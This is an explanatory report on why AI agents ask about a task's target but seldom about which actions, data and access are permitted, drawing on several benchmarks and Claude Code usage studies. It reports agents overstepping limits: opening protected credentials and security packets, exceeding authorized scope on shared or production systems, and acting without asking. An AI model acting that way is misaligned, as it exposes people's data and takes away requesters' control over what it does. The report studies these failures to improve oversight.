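# Why AI agents clarify the target of a task but rarely the permissible means

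## What separates the target of a task from the permissible means?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks instead of only writing answers. Given a request, it opens files, runs commands, queries databases or sends messages until it judges the work finished. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for agents that write and run code. The model proposes a command or a file edit, the software around it, called the harness, runs the proposal and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. The harness also puts together what the model reads and passes its questions to the requester, the person who gave the agent its task. Because the model and harness together shape what an agent does, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models in four harnesses.

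People rarely write down everything an agent needs. A request is underspecified when needed information is ambiguous or missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for missing information and treats ambiguity as a separate problem. Huang and colleagues use it for both. The wider sense is useful here because a requester can leave a permission unstated or state it too loosely to apply. An agent can respond to either kind of gap by searching for the answer, guessing, or asking. It might readily ask what it should produce but never ask what it may do along the way. To test whether agents behave this way, we first need to distinguish the two questions.

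### One request, three gaps

Suppose a sales manager writes to an agent at four in the afternoon: prepare the sales report by tonight.

The target of a task is what the task should produce or change. It includes the deliverable, the object the agent acts on and the criteria for being finished. When a manager requests a report, for example, questions about the target include which quarter it should cover, whether it should cover all regions or one, and whether it should be slides, a PDF or a spreadsheet. If the agent guesses wrong, the manager gets the wrong report and will probably notice on opening it.

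The agent could also build the totals with spreadsheet formulas or write a short script. The manager would allow either but may well prefer one, perhaps because a colleague has to maintain the file next quarter. This is a method preference, meaning the requester's preference among allowed approaches. If the agent guesses wrong, the manager is somewhat irritated and, at worst, the agent has to redo the work.

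The agent then finds that the report needs commissions, which are in a payroll database that its account happens to open. Two regional figures are missing, and the agent could ask the regional managers for them by email at nine in the evening, in the sales manager's name. The sales system denies the agent access, but a colleague's saved login would work. Whether the agent may take any of these steps depends on the permissible means, which are the actions, tools, data and access that the requester would allow it to use to reach the target. The list of tools in the harness determines only what the agent *can* do, and the manager may have given it far more access than this job needs.

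Unlike the other two mistakes, a mistake about permission can leave the report completely accurate and on time. The finished file doesn't show whose login fetched the numbers. A single mark for success therefore hides the problem, so it helps to score completion (whether the agent finished the task) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the limits on method). Huang and colleagues record a run in which the two scores differed. The agent had to configure access rights on a directory, and the wording of the request made the ban on certain records unclear. The agent followed the workflow and produced the required file, so it passed on completion, but it failed on compliance because its action log showed that it had opened a user access profile and an audit packet that were off limits.

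Limits like these usually work as side-constraints, which are limits on how a task may be done that hold whether or not breaking them would help finish it. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, in the book, the right not to be killed forbids killing one person even to stop someone else from killing three. Consent can lift such a limit, as when a boxer waives the right not to be struck. In the payroll case, the agent may use the database only if someone entitled to approve it does so, however close the deadline is. (For the colleague's login, that someone may not be the sales manager.) An agent that wants to go past a limit therefore needs to ask for permission, however useful it expects breaking the limit to be.

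### Asking for information and asking for approval

An agent makes a clarification request when it asks the requester for information or permission. Huang and colleagues use nearly the same definition and usefully exclude cases where an agent checks its own work or verifies what a tool returned, because the agent is not asking anyone.

An approval request is narrower than an open question about permissible means. It asks the requester to approve or reject one proposed action, such as running a query on the payroll table. An agent can ask an open question, such as "Which systems may I use for the commission figures?", before it has chosen a method, and the answer covers every later step. An approval request comes after the agent has chosen, and a yes covers only that action. The requester also has to work out from a line of code what the action would touch.

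The two also have different origins. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which a coding agent pauses for confirmation before any action that requires authorization. How often it pauses depends on the settings, which, according to Ji and colleagues, range from confirming every action, through approving low-risk edits automatically, to full autonomy. So an approval prompt may show only that the command was of a type that requires approval. It is weak evidence that the model noticed any uncertainty about what the requester would allow.

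Researchers often summarise clarification behaviour with an ask rate, the share of runs in which the agent makes at least one clarification request. This rate does not record what the agent asked about, so an agent that asks which quarter the manager wants and then opens the payroll database without asking permission still counts as having asked.

### Three benchmarks, one word

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Three of them take complete requests and remove parts or make them vague in a controlled way. This shared method makes the benchmarks look comparable, as does the category named "constraint" that two of them share.

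| Benchmark | What the researchers vary | What comes nearest to a limit | What that mostly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW (Pu and colleagues) | Goal, constraint, input, context | "Constraint": thresholds, date ranges, filters, rounding, methods | Details of the target, some method preferences |
| AM-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | Goal, context, constraint, each ambiguous or missing | "Constraint": permitted actions, access and approval rules, preservation requirements | Permissible means |
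| UnderSpecBench (Ji and colleagues) | Clarity of intent, certainty of the target object, blast radius | Blast radius: how far damage could spread | The stakes of a mistake |

In LHAW's example of a request to list the top customers, "top" could mean by revenue or by number of orders. Pu and colleagues classify this gap as a "constraint", but the answer decides which names appear on the list, so it is part of the target. The missing quarter in the sales report would also count as a constraint, because it is a time range. Even the entries under "method" tend to change the output. Whether an accountant applies first-in-first-out, for example, alters the figures as well as the way of reaching them. In one LHAW task, the agent formats a spreadsheet, and the removable "constraints" are the exact shade of blue for the header and the centring of the cells. The prompt also contains a real limit,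 an instruction not to change the original sheet, which stays in every version.

The way LHAW selects its gaps pushes in the same direction. A language model scores each piece of information in the request, at 0, 0.5 or 1, for criticality (does the task fail if the agent gets this wrong?) and for guessability (could the agent work it out anyway?). The two combine as

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

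A file name that nobody could guess, and without which the task fails, has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A ban on opening payroll data has a criticality of 0, because the report comes out the same whether or not the agent respects the ban. Its priority is therefore also 0, however impossible the ban is to guess. The result would differ only if the task's own checks tested for the breach. Pu and colleagues then run agents on the shortened requests and label a gap "benign" if the agents reach the same successful end state every time. A gap that concerns only permission would tend to get this label too. We can therefore learn little about permission from LHAW, though this is not a fault in a benchmark about finishing long tasks.

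AM-Bench comes much closer. In one task the agent must find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids tools that expose credentials, protected profiles or validation packets. The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions present the restricted records as part of the final submission. The "missing" version drops the ban but adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent could fairly take that instruction as permission, so this version tests more than the absence of a rule, and a failure to ask is easier to excuse than the label suggests.

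UnderSpecBench has no category for permitted methods. Ji and colleagues built 69 kinds of task from the routine work of running software systems, such as deleting old branches or restarting services. They wrote each request in 32 versions, combining four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the object (from a full name down to "the old one"), and two blast radii. The larger radius moves the operation from a contained setting to a shared or production system, where an error does more harm. This change doesn't remove a permission from the request, so an agent that ignores it shows a lack of caution, which is related to but different from a failure to ask about means.

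Pooling the "constraint" figures would therefore average questions about a shade of blue with questions about credentials. The conditions for asking also differ. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered; Huang and colleagues recorded questions but didn't reply; Ji and colleagues ran everything in autonomous mode with confirmations off. The scoring differs too. LHAW measures progress on the task, AM-Bench measures completion and compliance separately, and UnderSpecBench checks which objects changed and whether the action was broader than necessary. Comparisons between categories within one benchmark are much more reliable, and they suggest that agents ask fewer questions about limits.

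A fourth source does not settle the vocabulary either. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for spotting unsafe steps in records of agents' work, lists an unauthorised hotel booking under "goal constraint", a bank transfer without confirmation under "procedural constraint", and a misquoted hotel price under "factual constraint". By that usage, almost any requirement on an agent is a constraint.

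### Whose artifacts may go?

Even with careful definitions, some rules fall between the target and the permissible means. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to delete the stale experiment artifacts, the files left over from old test runs, for a certain range of tickets. Several people keep artifacts in the same store, and the developer doesn't specify whose the agent may delete. Yang and colleagues found that adding an ownership rule reversed an automatic checker's decision on the same deletion.

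The developer could have written "delete my stale artifacts", where ownership helps identify the object, which is part of the target. "Delete the stale artifacts, but leave other people's alone" would rule out exactly the same deletions, but it reads as a limit on means.

Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, contrasts two ways of building a rule into a moral theory. The theory can forbid a type of act whatever the agent is trying to achieve, or it can give the agent an end that it can reach only by not acting that way. Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, shows how to turn any theory's bans into a goal. If *f*(A) is 0 when the theory forbids action A and 1 when it does not, then "maximise *f*" is a goal that agrees with the bans in every case. Nozick reasonably thought such functions gimmicky, but they show that phrasing a rule as a goal or a ban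 does not determine whether it belongs to the target or to the means.

A case where breaking a rule would help the task can show whether the rule is one aim among several or a side-constraint. Suppose a developer wants to free fifty gigabytes on a shared store, but the developer's own stale artifacts total only thirty. If sparing colleagues' files is one aim among several, the agent can weigh it against the missing twenty gigabytes, and might delete those files if the disk is full enough. If it is a side-constraint, the shortfall is no reason to delete them, and the agent should stop at thirty and say so, or ask. Most people who share a store with colleagues would intend a side-constraint.

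From here on, this report classifies rules by that test, regardless of their wording. A rule that tells the agent which things the requester wants changed belongs to the target. A rule that forbids touching certain things, even when doing so would help, belongs to the permissible means, as the ownership rule does. "Which of these three branches do you mean?" is therefore a question about the target, while "May I delete artifacts that belong to other people?" is a question about means. Other authors draw the line elsewhere or let the categories overlap. Ji and colleagues, for example, score acting on the wrong object separately from exceeding the authorized scope, but they include a resource with a different owner in their account of both.

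A bare "Whose artifacts?" is still hard to classify, because the agent may only want to know which list to work from. A requester can prevent the question with a scope statement, an explicit sentence in the request that says what the agent may act on or do. Yang and colleagues' statement for this kind of task permits deleting only artifacts in the development environment that belong to a user named alex and to one named component. It both identifies the target and sets the limit, so the agent need not know which of the two it was missing.

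## Do agents ask about limits less often than about goals?

The most direct evidence available suggests that agents do ask about limits less often than about goals. In AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, agents asked the requester something in 31.8% of runs when the request left out the goal, and in 4.9% when it left out the limits on method. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the agents themselves, because a missing goal was far easier to notice than a missing limit. When the request contained both a goal and a limit but worded one of them vaguely, agents asked in 13.2% of runs with a vague goal and 5.8% of runs with a vague limit. This comparison is probably fairer, and the difference is smaller. Three other benchmarks provide less direct evidence, and one of them seems at first to contradict AM-Bench.

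### Six gaps in the same 48 tasks

Huang and colleagues adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses. Most are ordinary office or systems work, such as merging sales records, scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio or repairing a broken Python installation. Each task has one complete request and six flawed versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context here means the information an agent needs to find and use its materials, such as which of several sales files is authoritative. Five models (two DeepSeek v4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses. That makes 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each version of the request.

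The researchers gave each task a small set of tools. Some did the job, others offered a similar but wrong source or deliverable, and a few opened protected material that the complete request forbade. After each run, a program scored compliance and completion, and completion required the prescribed steps as well as the result. GPT-5.5, a language model, marked the runs that contained a clarification request, and the researchers audited its labels. A request counted even if the agent kept working without an answer.

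With the complete request, agents completed 77.0% of runs and complied in 98.7%. With the damaged requests, the results were:

| What was wrong with the request | Ask rate | Completion | Compliance | Both completed and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
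| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal mostly kept to the limits and failed to finish, but they did not always stop to ask. For GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished and within the limits, and the agent had asked a question in only 55 of those 112.

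Agents that weren't given the limits finished as often as usual, but none of the 2,880 runs was both complete and compliant. The program scored every run against the rules in the complete request, including rules the agent had never seen, so neither this result nor the 4.7% compliance rate measures disobedience. When agents could read the rule, they nearly always followed it. Huang and colleagues looked at GLM-5.3 in Codex on 33 tasks where the same types of restricted tool were available in every version. The agent exposed protected material in none of 99 runs with the complete request, in 56 of 99 with an ambiguous ban, and in 98 of 99 with no ban. It could evidently do these tasks without the protected material. If it had asked and learned of the ban, it would very probably have followed it.

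In a task that required compiling a report on access logs, the finished reports didn't show which files the agent had opened. In one Codex run with the ambiguous ban, DeepSeek v4 Pro opened a retention profile and a security packet containing secrets. In another harness, given the same ban, it produced the report without opening either. Its twelve reports, from both the complete and the ambiguous requests, were byte-for-byte identical, and it asked no questions in any of the runs.

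All 20 pairings of model and harness asked more often when the goal was missing than when constraints were missing. With ambiguous wording, 19 asked more often when the goal was the ambiguous part, and one asked equally often in both cases. If anything, the averages overstate how often a typical pairing asks when constraints are missing, because three pairings, all in a harness called NullClaw, account for about 62% of the runs in which an agent asked anything under that condition. The median pairing asked in 31.9% of runs with a missing goal and in 1.4% (2 of 144) with missing constraints. However, all the pairings worked on the same 48 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show whether the difference would appear with other tasks.

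### What happened in the runs where agents did ask

An ask rate counts questions about anything, so agents would probably have asked some of the questions behind the 4.9% even if the constraints had been included. With the complete request, NullClaw's ask rate was still 6.3 points above the average of the other three harnesses, so the rate across all four must have been at least a quarter of that, or 1.6%. If agents ask those other questions at the same rate when the constraints are missing, leaving the constraints out added at most 3.3 points.

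We can also infer how the runs in which the agent asked a question turned out, using figures that Huang and colleagues report for another purpose. To estimate how much an answer would have helped, they replaced the score of each of these runs with the average score of the same model and harness on the same task with the complete request. When constraints were missing from the request, this raised compliance across all runs by 4.7 percentage points. Only 4.9% of runs had their scores replaced, so, allowing for rounding, the agent must have broken the ban in at least 94% of the runs in which it asked a question. The same calculation for completion shows that it also finished the task in more than a third of those runs.

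The agent may have asked about something else, asked only after opening the record, or asked beforehand and gone ahead when it received no reply. The published totals don't separate these cases. In all of them, it would have been more useful for the agent to ask about the restricted record and leave it closed until someone answered.

A run with a missing goal shows the contrast. GLM-5.3, working in Codex on the access settings of a shared directory, had instructions that allowed only a preliminary inspection. It listed its tools, read the policy, and then asked which permission configuration the requester wanted and what the final action should be. It had created nothing by then, so an answer would have arrived in time. (The question contains the word "permission", but it concerns the settings that the agent should produce, which makes it a question about the target.)

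### How much more asking might recover

Huang and colleagues break down the estimated gain from answering agents' questions as

gain = ask rate × (recovery − loss).

Recovery measures how much success the answers would add, per asking run, in runs that had failed. Loss is a small correction for asking runs that had succeeded anyway, because the same agent sometimes fails even with the complete request. With a missing goal, this gives

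0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009) ≈ 0.240,

a gain of about 24 percentage points in the share of runs that are both complete and compliant. With missing constraints, it gives

0.049 × (0.648 − 0) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 points. The loss is zero here because no run had succeeded.

The shortfall is therefore about 20.8 points. If agents asked as often when constraints were missing as when goals were missing, and recovery stayed the same, the gain would be 0.318 × 0.648 ≈ 0.206, or 20.6 points, which would make up 17.4 points of the shortfall. If recovery rose to the level for goals instead and the ask rate stayed at 4.9%, the gain would be only 3.7 points. On these figures, most of the shortfall comes from agents not asking. Agents' questions reached 37.0% of the failures that a complete request would have prevented when goals were missing, compared with 4.2% when constraints were missing.

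The 20.6 points are an extrapolation. The 64.8% recovery rate comes from about 142 runs, most of them from the three NullClaw pairings. Asking at the higher rate would add nearly 800 runs, many from agents that now hardly ask. Since no run with missing constraints succeeded, recovery is the asking agents' success rate on the same tasks when given the complete request. That rate is 76.5% across all 20 pairings. If the extra questions came evenly from all pairings and tasks, the same formula would give about 24 points.

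The error could easily run the other way. The method assumes that an answer supplies everything missing from the request and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. It also ignores whatever the agent did before asking. An agent that learns the goal late can still fix its report, but one that asks about a credentials file after opening it has already exposed the credentials. Nearly every run in which the agent asked when constraints were missing also contained a breach, so even the 3.2 points may be too high.

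The similarity of the two recovery rates (76.4% and 64.8%) is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are calculated from agents' scores with complete requests. Nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so the experiment cannot show whether agents use answers about limits as well as they use answers about goals.

### Was there anything to notice?

An agent can only ask about a gap if it has some reason to suspect one. In AM-Bench, a missing goal is hard to overlook. For example, one request names an input file and lists the material the agent must leave alone, but doesn't specify what to do with the file.

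A request with missing constraints still seems workable. In the meeting task, the researchers removed the ban from the request and also rewrote the tool descriptions. The original description of the validation packet included a warning that it exposes protected credentials and is not needed. The rewritten description offers "the complete validation packet for this task". The ask rates are consistent with agents having little sign that a constraint was missing. Removing a vague goal raised the rate from 13.2% to 31.8%, while removing a vague ban lowered it slightly, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

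This is why the ambiguous requests are the better test. They contain wording the agent could question. The published examples also leave roughly the same amount to the agent's judgment. The vague goal leaves it to pick a suitable summary of a file, and the vague ban in the meeting task leaves it to decide whether it needs a readiness profile. Agents still asked roughly 2.3 times as often in the goal version. The match is imperfect, though, because the misleading tool descriptions that accompany the vague ban give the agent a reason to think the matter is settled. Under the vague goal, the request and tools leave several deliverables plausible, so the agent still has a reason to be unsure.

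Another objection is that the researchers planted the restricted tools. A real meeting scheduler seldom has access to privileged credentials alongside the calendar. The breach rates are therefore a poor forecast of ordinary work, because the restricted tool is always available and has a relevant-sounding name. This is a less serious problem for the ask rates, since a suspicious-looking tool, if anything, gives an agent one more reason to ask.

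The lack of replies is harder to dismiss. The agents worked under a 300-second limit, and the Codex harness ran non-interactively with approval prompts bypassed. An agent may sensibly not ask if it has reason to think nobody will answer. This setup probably lowered the ask rate in every condition, but it may have lowered it more for limits, because an agent can carry on without being told about a ban but can do little without a goal. Huang and colleagues did not test a version in which the requester answers, so we don't know how large this effect is.

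### Uncertain objects and dangerous commands

Ji and colleagues released UnderSpecBench in July 2026. Each of its 69 task families is based on a documented incident, such as the 2017 deletion of GitLab's production database, a known security flaw, or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each family has 32 versions of its request, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. Agents worked in isolated containers with real versions of lighter tools such as Git and imitations of heavier services. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run, and checked the differences against a list of what the agent should have changed and what it should have left alone.

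The study tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek v4 in five pairings of model and harness. The first two models are older and smaller than most of those in AM-Bench. Ji and colleagues counted a question only when the agent took no action, so their ask rates are not comparable with AM-Bench's. A language model classified how these runs ended. A human annotator checked 100 cases, agreed with the model in 85 and found seven others unclear.

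Ask rates ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek v4 to 44.5% for Haiku in the Claude Code harness. They rose steadily as the request identified the object less precisely, but not as the intended action became vaguer. From the clearest to the vaguest of the four action levels, the rates for Haiku in Claude Code were 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6%.

The blast radius made little difference to how often the agent asked. The rate was 42.0% for the smaller radius and 47.1% for the larger. Ji and colleagues describe this as flat, which slightly understates the five-point rise. These figures also appear to be for Haiku in Claude Code, because its overall rate lies midway between them.

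Agents also acted about as often at either blast radius, in 65.5% of runs at the smaller and 64.0% at the larger. DeepSeek v4, which acted in 83% of its runs, contributes disproportionately to those totals, but weighting the five pairings equally still gives only a slight fall, from 58.0% to 55.9%. The wording of the request mattered more for Haiku in Claude Code, which acted in 65.3% of runs when the request fully named the object and 36.4% when the request was vaguest. The larger blast radius lowered that pairing's rate only from 50.0% to 46.8%.

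So these agents became more hesitant when they didn't know which thing to change, but hardly more hesitant when a mistake would do more harm. An action with a larger blast radius can still be permitted, so this result does not necessarily mean the agents were indifferent to limits. A developer who asks for a restart of a named production service may be entitled to order it and may mean exactly that, though it would often be prudent for the agent to ask for confirmation. The comparison is also uneven, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, because blast radius has fewer levels than the other two factors.

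Their measure of excessive scope comes closer to permissible means. It counts runs in which the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task required, or acted outside the scope it had authority over. Among runs in which agents acted, 31.4% exceeded the scope even when the request fully named the object, and 87.0% did when the object was vaguest. Knowing the target evidently did not keep agents to a suitably narrow method. However, the 31.4% includes requests that named the object but left the action vague, and the researchers concede that the minimum scope is debatable for a few tasks.

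Their headline figure needs care. According to the abstract, 55.8–67.8% of *runs* violate at least one boundary, meaning that the agent changed the wrong object or exceeded its scope. The results table gives 27.0–46.3% of all runs. Dividing by the share of runs in which the agent acted resolves the conflict: for Haiku in Claude Code, 27.0 ÷ 48.4 is 55.8%, and for Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, 32.6 ÷ 48.1 is 67.8%. The higher range therefore describes runs in which the agent acted, as the paper's introduction correctly puts it. (The table's column for runs in which the agent neither did the task nor crossed a boundary can't be right either. Added to the other two outcomes, it brings the totals to between 115% and 121%.)

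In the corrected figures, DeepSeek v4 asked least often and acted most often. It did exactly the right thing in 36.8% of runs and crossed a boundary in 46.3%, both the highest shares of any model. A score based only on completed tasks would have favoured it despite the boundary crossings.

### When somebody answers

Unlike AM-Bench, two benchmarks answer the agent's questions. One is LHAW, which uses a simulated user. Pu and colleagues report how often agents asked by model and by the source of the tasks, but not by type of missing information, so their rates cannot show whether agents asked less often about limits than about goals. On tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, the rates range from 50% for Gemini 3 Flash to 97% for GPT-5.2. On code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash asked in 0% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 81%. The agents' instructions also warned that the task might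 be missing critical information and told them to ask for it. The requests quoted in the AM-Bench paper contain no such warning.

Pu and colleagues report how much the chance to ask improved results for each type of missing information, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 30.8 points where goal information was missing and by 40.8 points where "constraint" information was missing. The other four models also gained more on constraints there, but the results followed no consistent order on tasks from the other two sources. Some requests lacked two pieces of information and count under both types, which blurs the comparison.

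LHAW's constraints are mostly details of the target, so these results suggest that agents can recover a missing "constraint" by asking when it determines the output. The low rates in AM-Bench are therefore not good evidence that agents are reluctant to ask about everything labeled a constraint.

The apparent contradiction comes from *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 516 everyday digital tasks in simulated shopping, email, music and other apps. In 102 of the tasks, the request is underspecified and the agent must ask, for example, which of two saved notes to attach to an email. Another 102 require the agent to get the user's confirmation before going ahead. The rest are impossible as stated or combine several of these difficulties. Each task had a list of questions that the agent needed to ask, and a simulated user answered them. An agent passed only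 if it asked all of them and left the apps in the right state.

All eleven agents tested asked a larger share of the expected questions in the confirmation tasks than in the underspecified tasks. The best agent overall was Claude Opus 4.7 in a harness that lets the model write code. It asked 61.8% of the expected questions in the underspecified tasks and passed 50.0% of those tasks. In the confirmation tasks, it asked 75.1% of the expected questions and passed 60.8% of the tasks. If confirmation stands for limits and clarification for goals, this is the reverse of the AM-Bench result.

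But in the examples Chen and colleagues print, the user has asked for the confirmation in advance. One user, whose brother tends to forget items when he sends money for shopping, tells the agent to raise any mismatch between the payment and the total price. Another wants to hear about any gift-wrapped item before the agent returns it, and specifies which details the message must include. An agent that asks in these cases is following a stated rule, so it doesn't have to suspect a limit the user left out. In one task, buying a coffee maker, the user's condition for confirming isn't met, and the agent should buy without asking.

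The agents' general instructions give them "complete permission to operate" across the user's accounts and tell them to seek confirmation if a request would use substantial resources or seems to offend common sense. These instructions leave little unstated about which accounts or data the agents may use, so the benchmark hardly tests whether they would ask about it.

Asking for confirmation also affects the result in these tasks, whereas most of the breaches in AM-Bench don't. When the simulated user refused to answer, GPT-5.5's success on the confirmation tasks fell from 58.8% to 22.6%, because the reply often changed what the agent should buy, send or return. An agent that didn't ask would usually get the order or recipient wrong.

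In AppWorld-UL, most agents asked around three quarters of the confirmation questions that their tasks called for. When told to ask, then, current models can recognise a condition for asking, stop, and send the user a usable request for approval. This rules out a simple inability to ask as the explanation for the low rates in AM-Bench.

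## What do agents ask about in real use?

In real use, agents often ask about method as well as the target, and they sometimes ask for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to consult its user, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Agents may still seldom ask whether a method is allowed, but records of real use are poor evidence on this because the available counts don't separate questions about permission from other questions about method.

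### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from interactive Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Claude read each pause or interruption with the surrounding session, gave a reason for it, and grouped similar reasons. The researchers merged some groups by hand and edited their names, but they couldn't check the underlying sessions because of privacy rules.

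| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| To present a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | Method preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about the system |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Mostly the target |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | Access the agent lacks |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | Permission, or a check on the plan |

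The right-hand column is an interpretation, since Anthropic didn't sort the reasons this way. The shares add up to 92%, and none of the reasons is that the agent had finished. The percentages must therefore be shares of the stops in which Claude needed something from the user, so they don't measure how often it asked.

Access and approval account for 23% of stops and vague requests for only 13%, but this doesn't necessarily reverse the AM-Bench result, because the categories don't separate questions about what the user prefers from questions about what is allowed. Suppose an agent offers to query the live customer database or to work from last week's export. The user might pick the export because it is quicker, or because the agent shouldn't be using the live database. Either way, the stop would probably count towards the 35%. The 11% is also mixed, because "Shall I go ahead?" can be a request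 for permission or a check that the agent has understood the job.

The 12% is even weaker evidence, because an agent that lacks a password has to ask for it or find a way around it. The sales report example is a harder test, since the payroll database opens without a password and the agent has to consider whether it should be using it.

These shares also depend on how often each kind of gap arises. In a hypothetical 1,000 turns, the request is vague 100 times and the agent's permission is doubtful 500 times. If the agent asks 13 questions about the vague requests and 11 about permission, the totals are similar, but it has asked in 13% of the vague cases and 2.2% of the cases where permission was doubtful. AM-Bench controlled the number of gaps, whereas Anthropic counted only the stops that happened, and the company cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

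Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and interprets this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also offer more approaches, so the increase could be mostly questions about which one the user prefers.

### Questions that come from the harness

The harness handles some permission questions before the model would ask them. Anthropic's developer documentation describes two channels. When Claude tries to use a tool that no setting has already approved, the harness pauses and asks the user. When Claude needs direction, it calls a question tool, which presents one to four multiple-choice questions. The documentation describes this second channel as being for tasks with "multiple valid approaches". A tool meant for choosing among valid approaches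 will naturally collect questions about preference, which makes their large share in Anthropic's table less surprising.

By default, Claude Code prompts the user to approve each action, so the model has little reason to ask the same thing in words. Users can turn these prompts off, in which case the model itself would have to raise any doubt about permission. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. It is unclear whether the 11% in the table includes any of these approval prompts. Comparing sessions with and without automatic approval would show whether the model asks more often when the prompts are off.

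A standing approval for a type of command is also cruder than the judgment people make. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same permission acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another, depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Some wanted the agent to stay within a particular folder. (Nor does a prompt guarantee much thought, since users of Claude Code reportedly approve 93% of them.)

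Plan mode complicates the count further. The agent explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything, and clarifying questions are especially common at this stage, according to the documentation. The plan itself also serves as a request for approval, whether or not the model asks a question. Instructions to the model can rule out some approval questions. One example is a planning prompt in what appears to be a copy of OpenAI's open-source Codex harness, added in a change titled *Feat: plan mode prompt update*. It reserves the question tool for decisions that materially change the plan and tells the model not to use it for "should I proceed?". An agent following that prompt would ask fewer permission questions, however uncertain it was.

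### Questions and corrections in public transcripts

Outsiders can check some of this in public transcripts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, and about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

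Baumann and colleagues call this low rate surprising, and it conflicts with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it. Much of the difference may come from how the questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of the question tool, which would miss a question that Claude types at the end of a reply, whereas Anthropic had a model read the completed turns. The users also differ. SWE-chat draws on early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own code repository.

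Baumann and colleagues don't break the questions down by subject. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents optimising kernels, the routines that run on graphics processors, provides one of the few counts by type. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the human 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. Whether the work is finished is part of the target, so about two thirds of the questions concerned the target at least in part. But the project's harness sent the agent back to work 59 times when it tried to stop, so questions about stopping were probably much more common than they would be in ordinary office work.

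Users' corrections are more informative about method. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify the user in each session as one of four types. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects *how* the agent pursues it. Users who changed *what* they wanted were much rarer, accounting for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of the others. The model matched the human labels in only 69% of test cases, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

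This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Developers evidently let the agent choose the method and then correct parts of it as they see the results. Most of those corrections presumably concern preferences or technical details. But a developer who lets an agent choose the method has not agreed to every method it could use.

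Occasionally, users do correct an agent for doing something nobody requested. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked the agent to update a README file (the introductory text of a software project), but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such episodes in 20,574 real sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. It counted an episode only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidates, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

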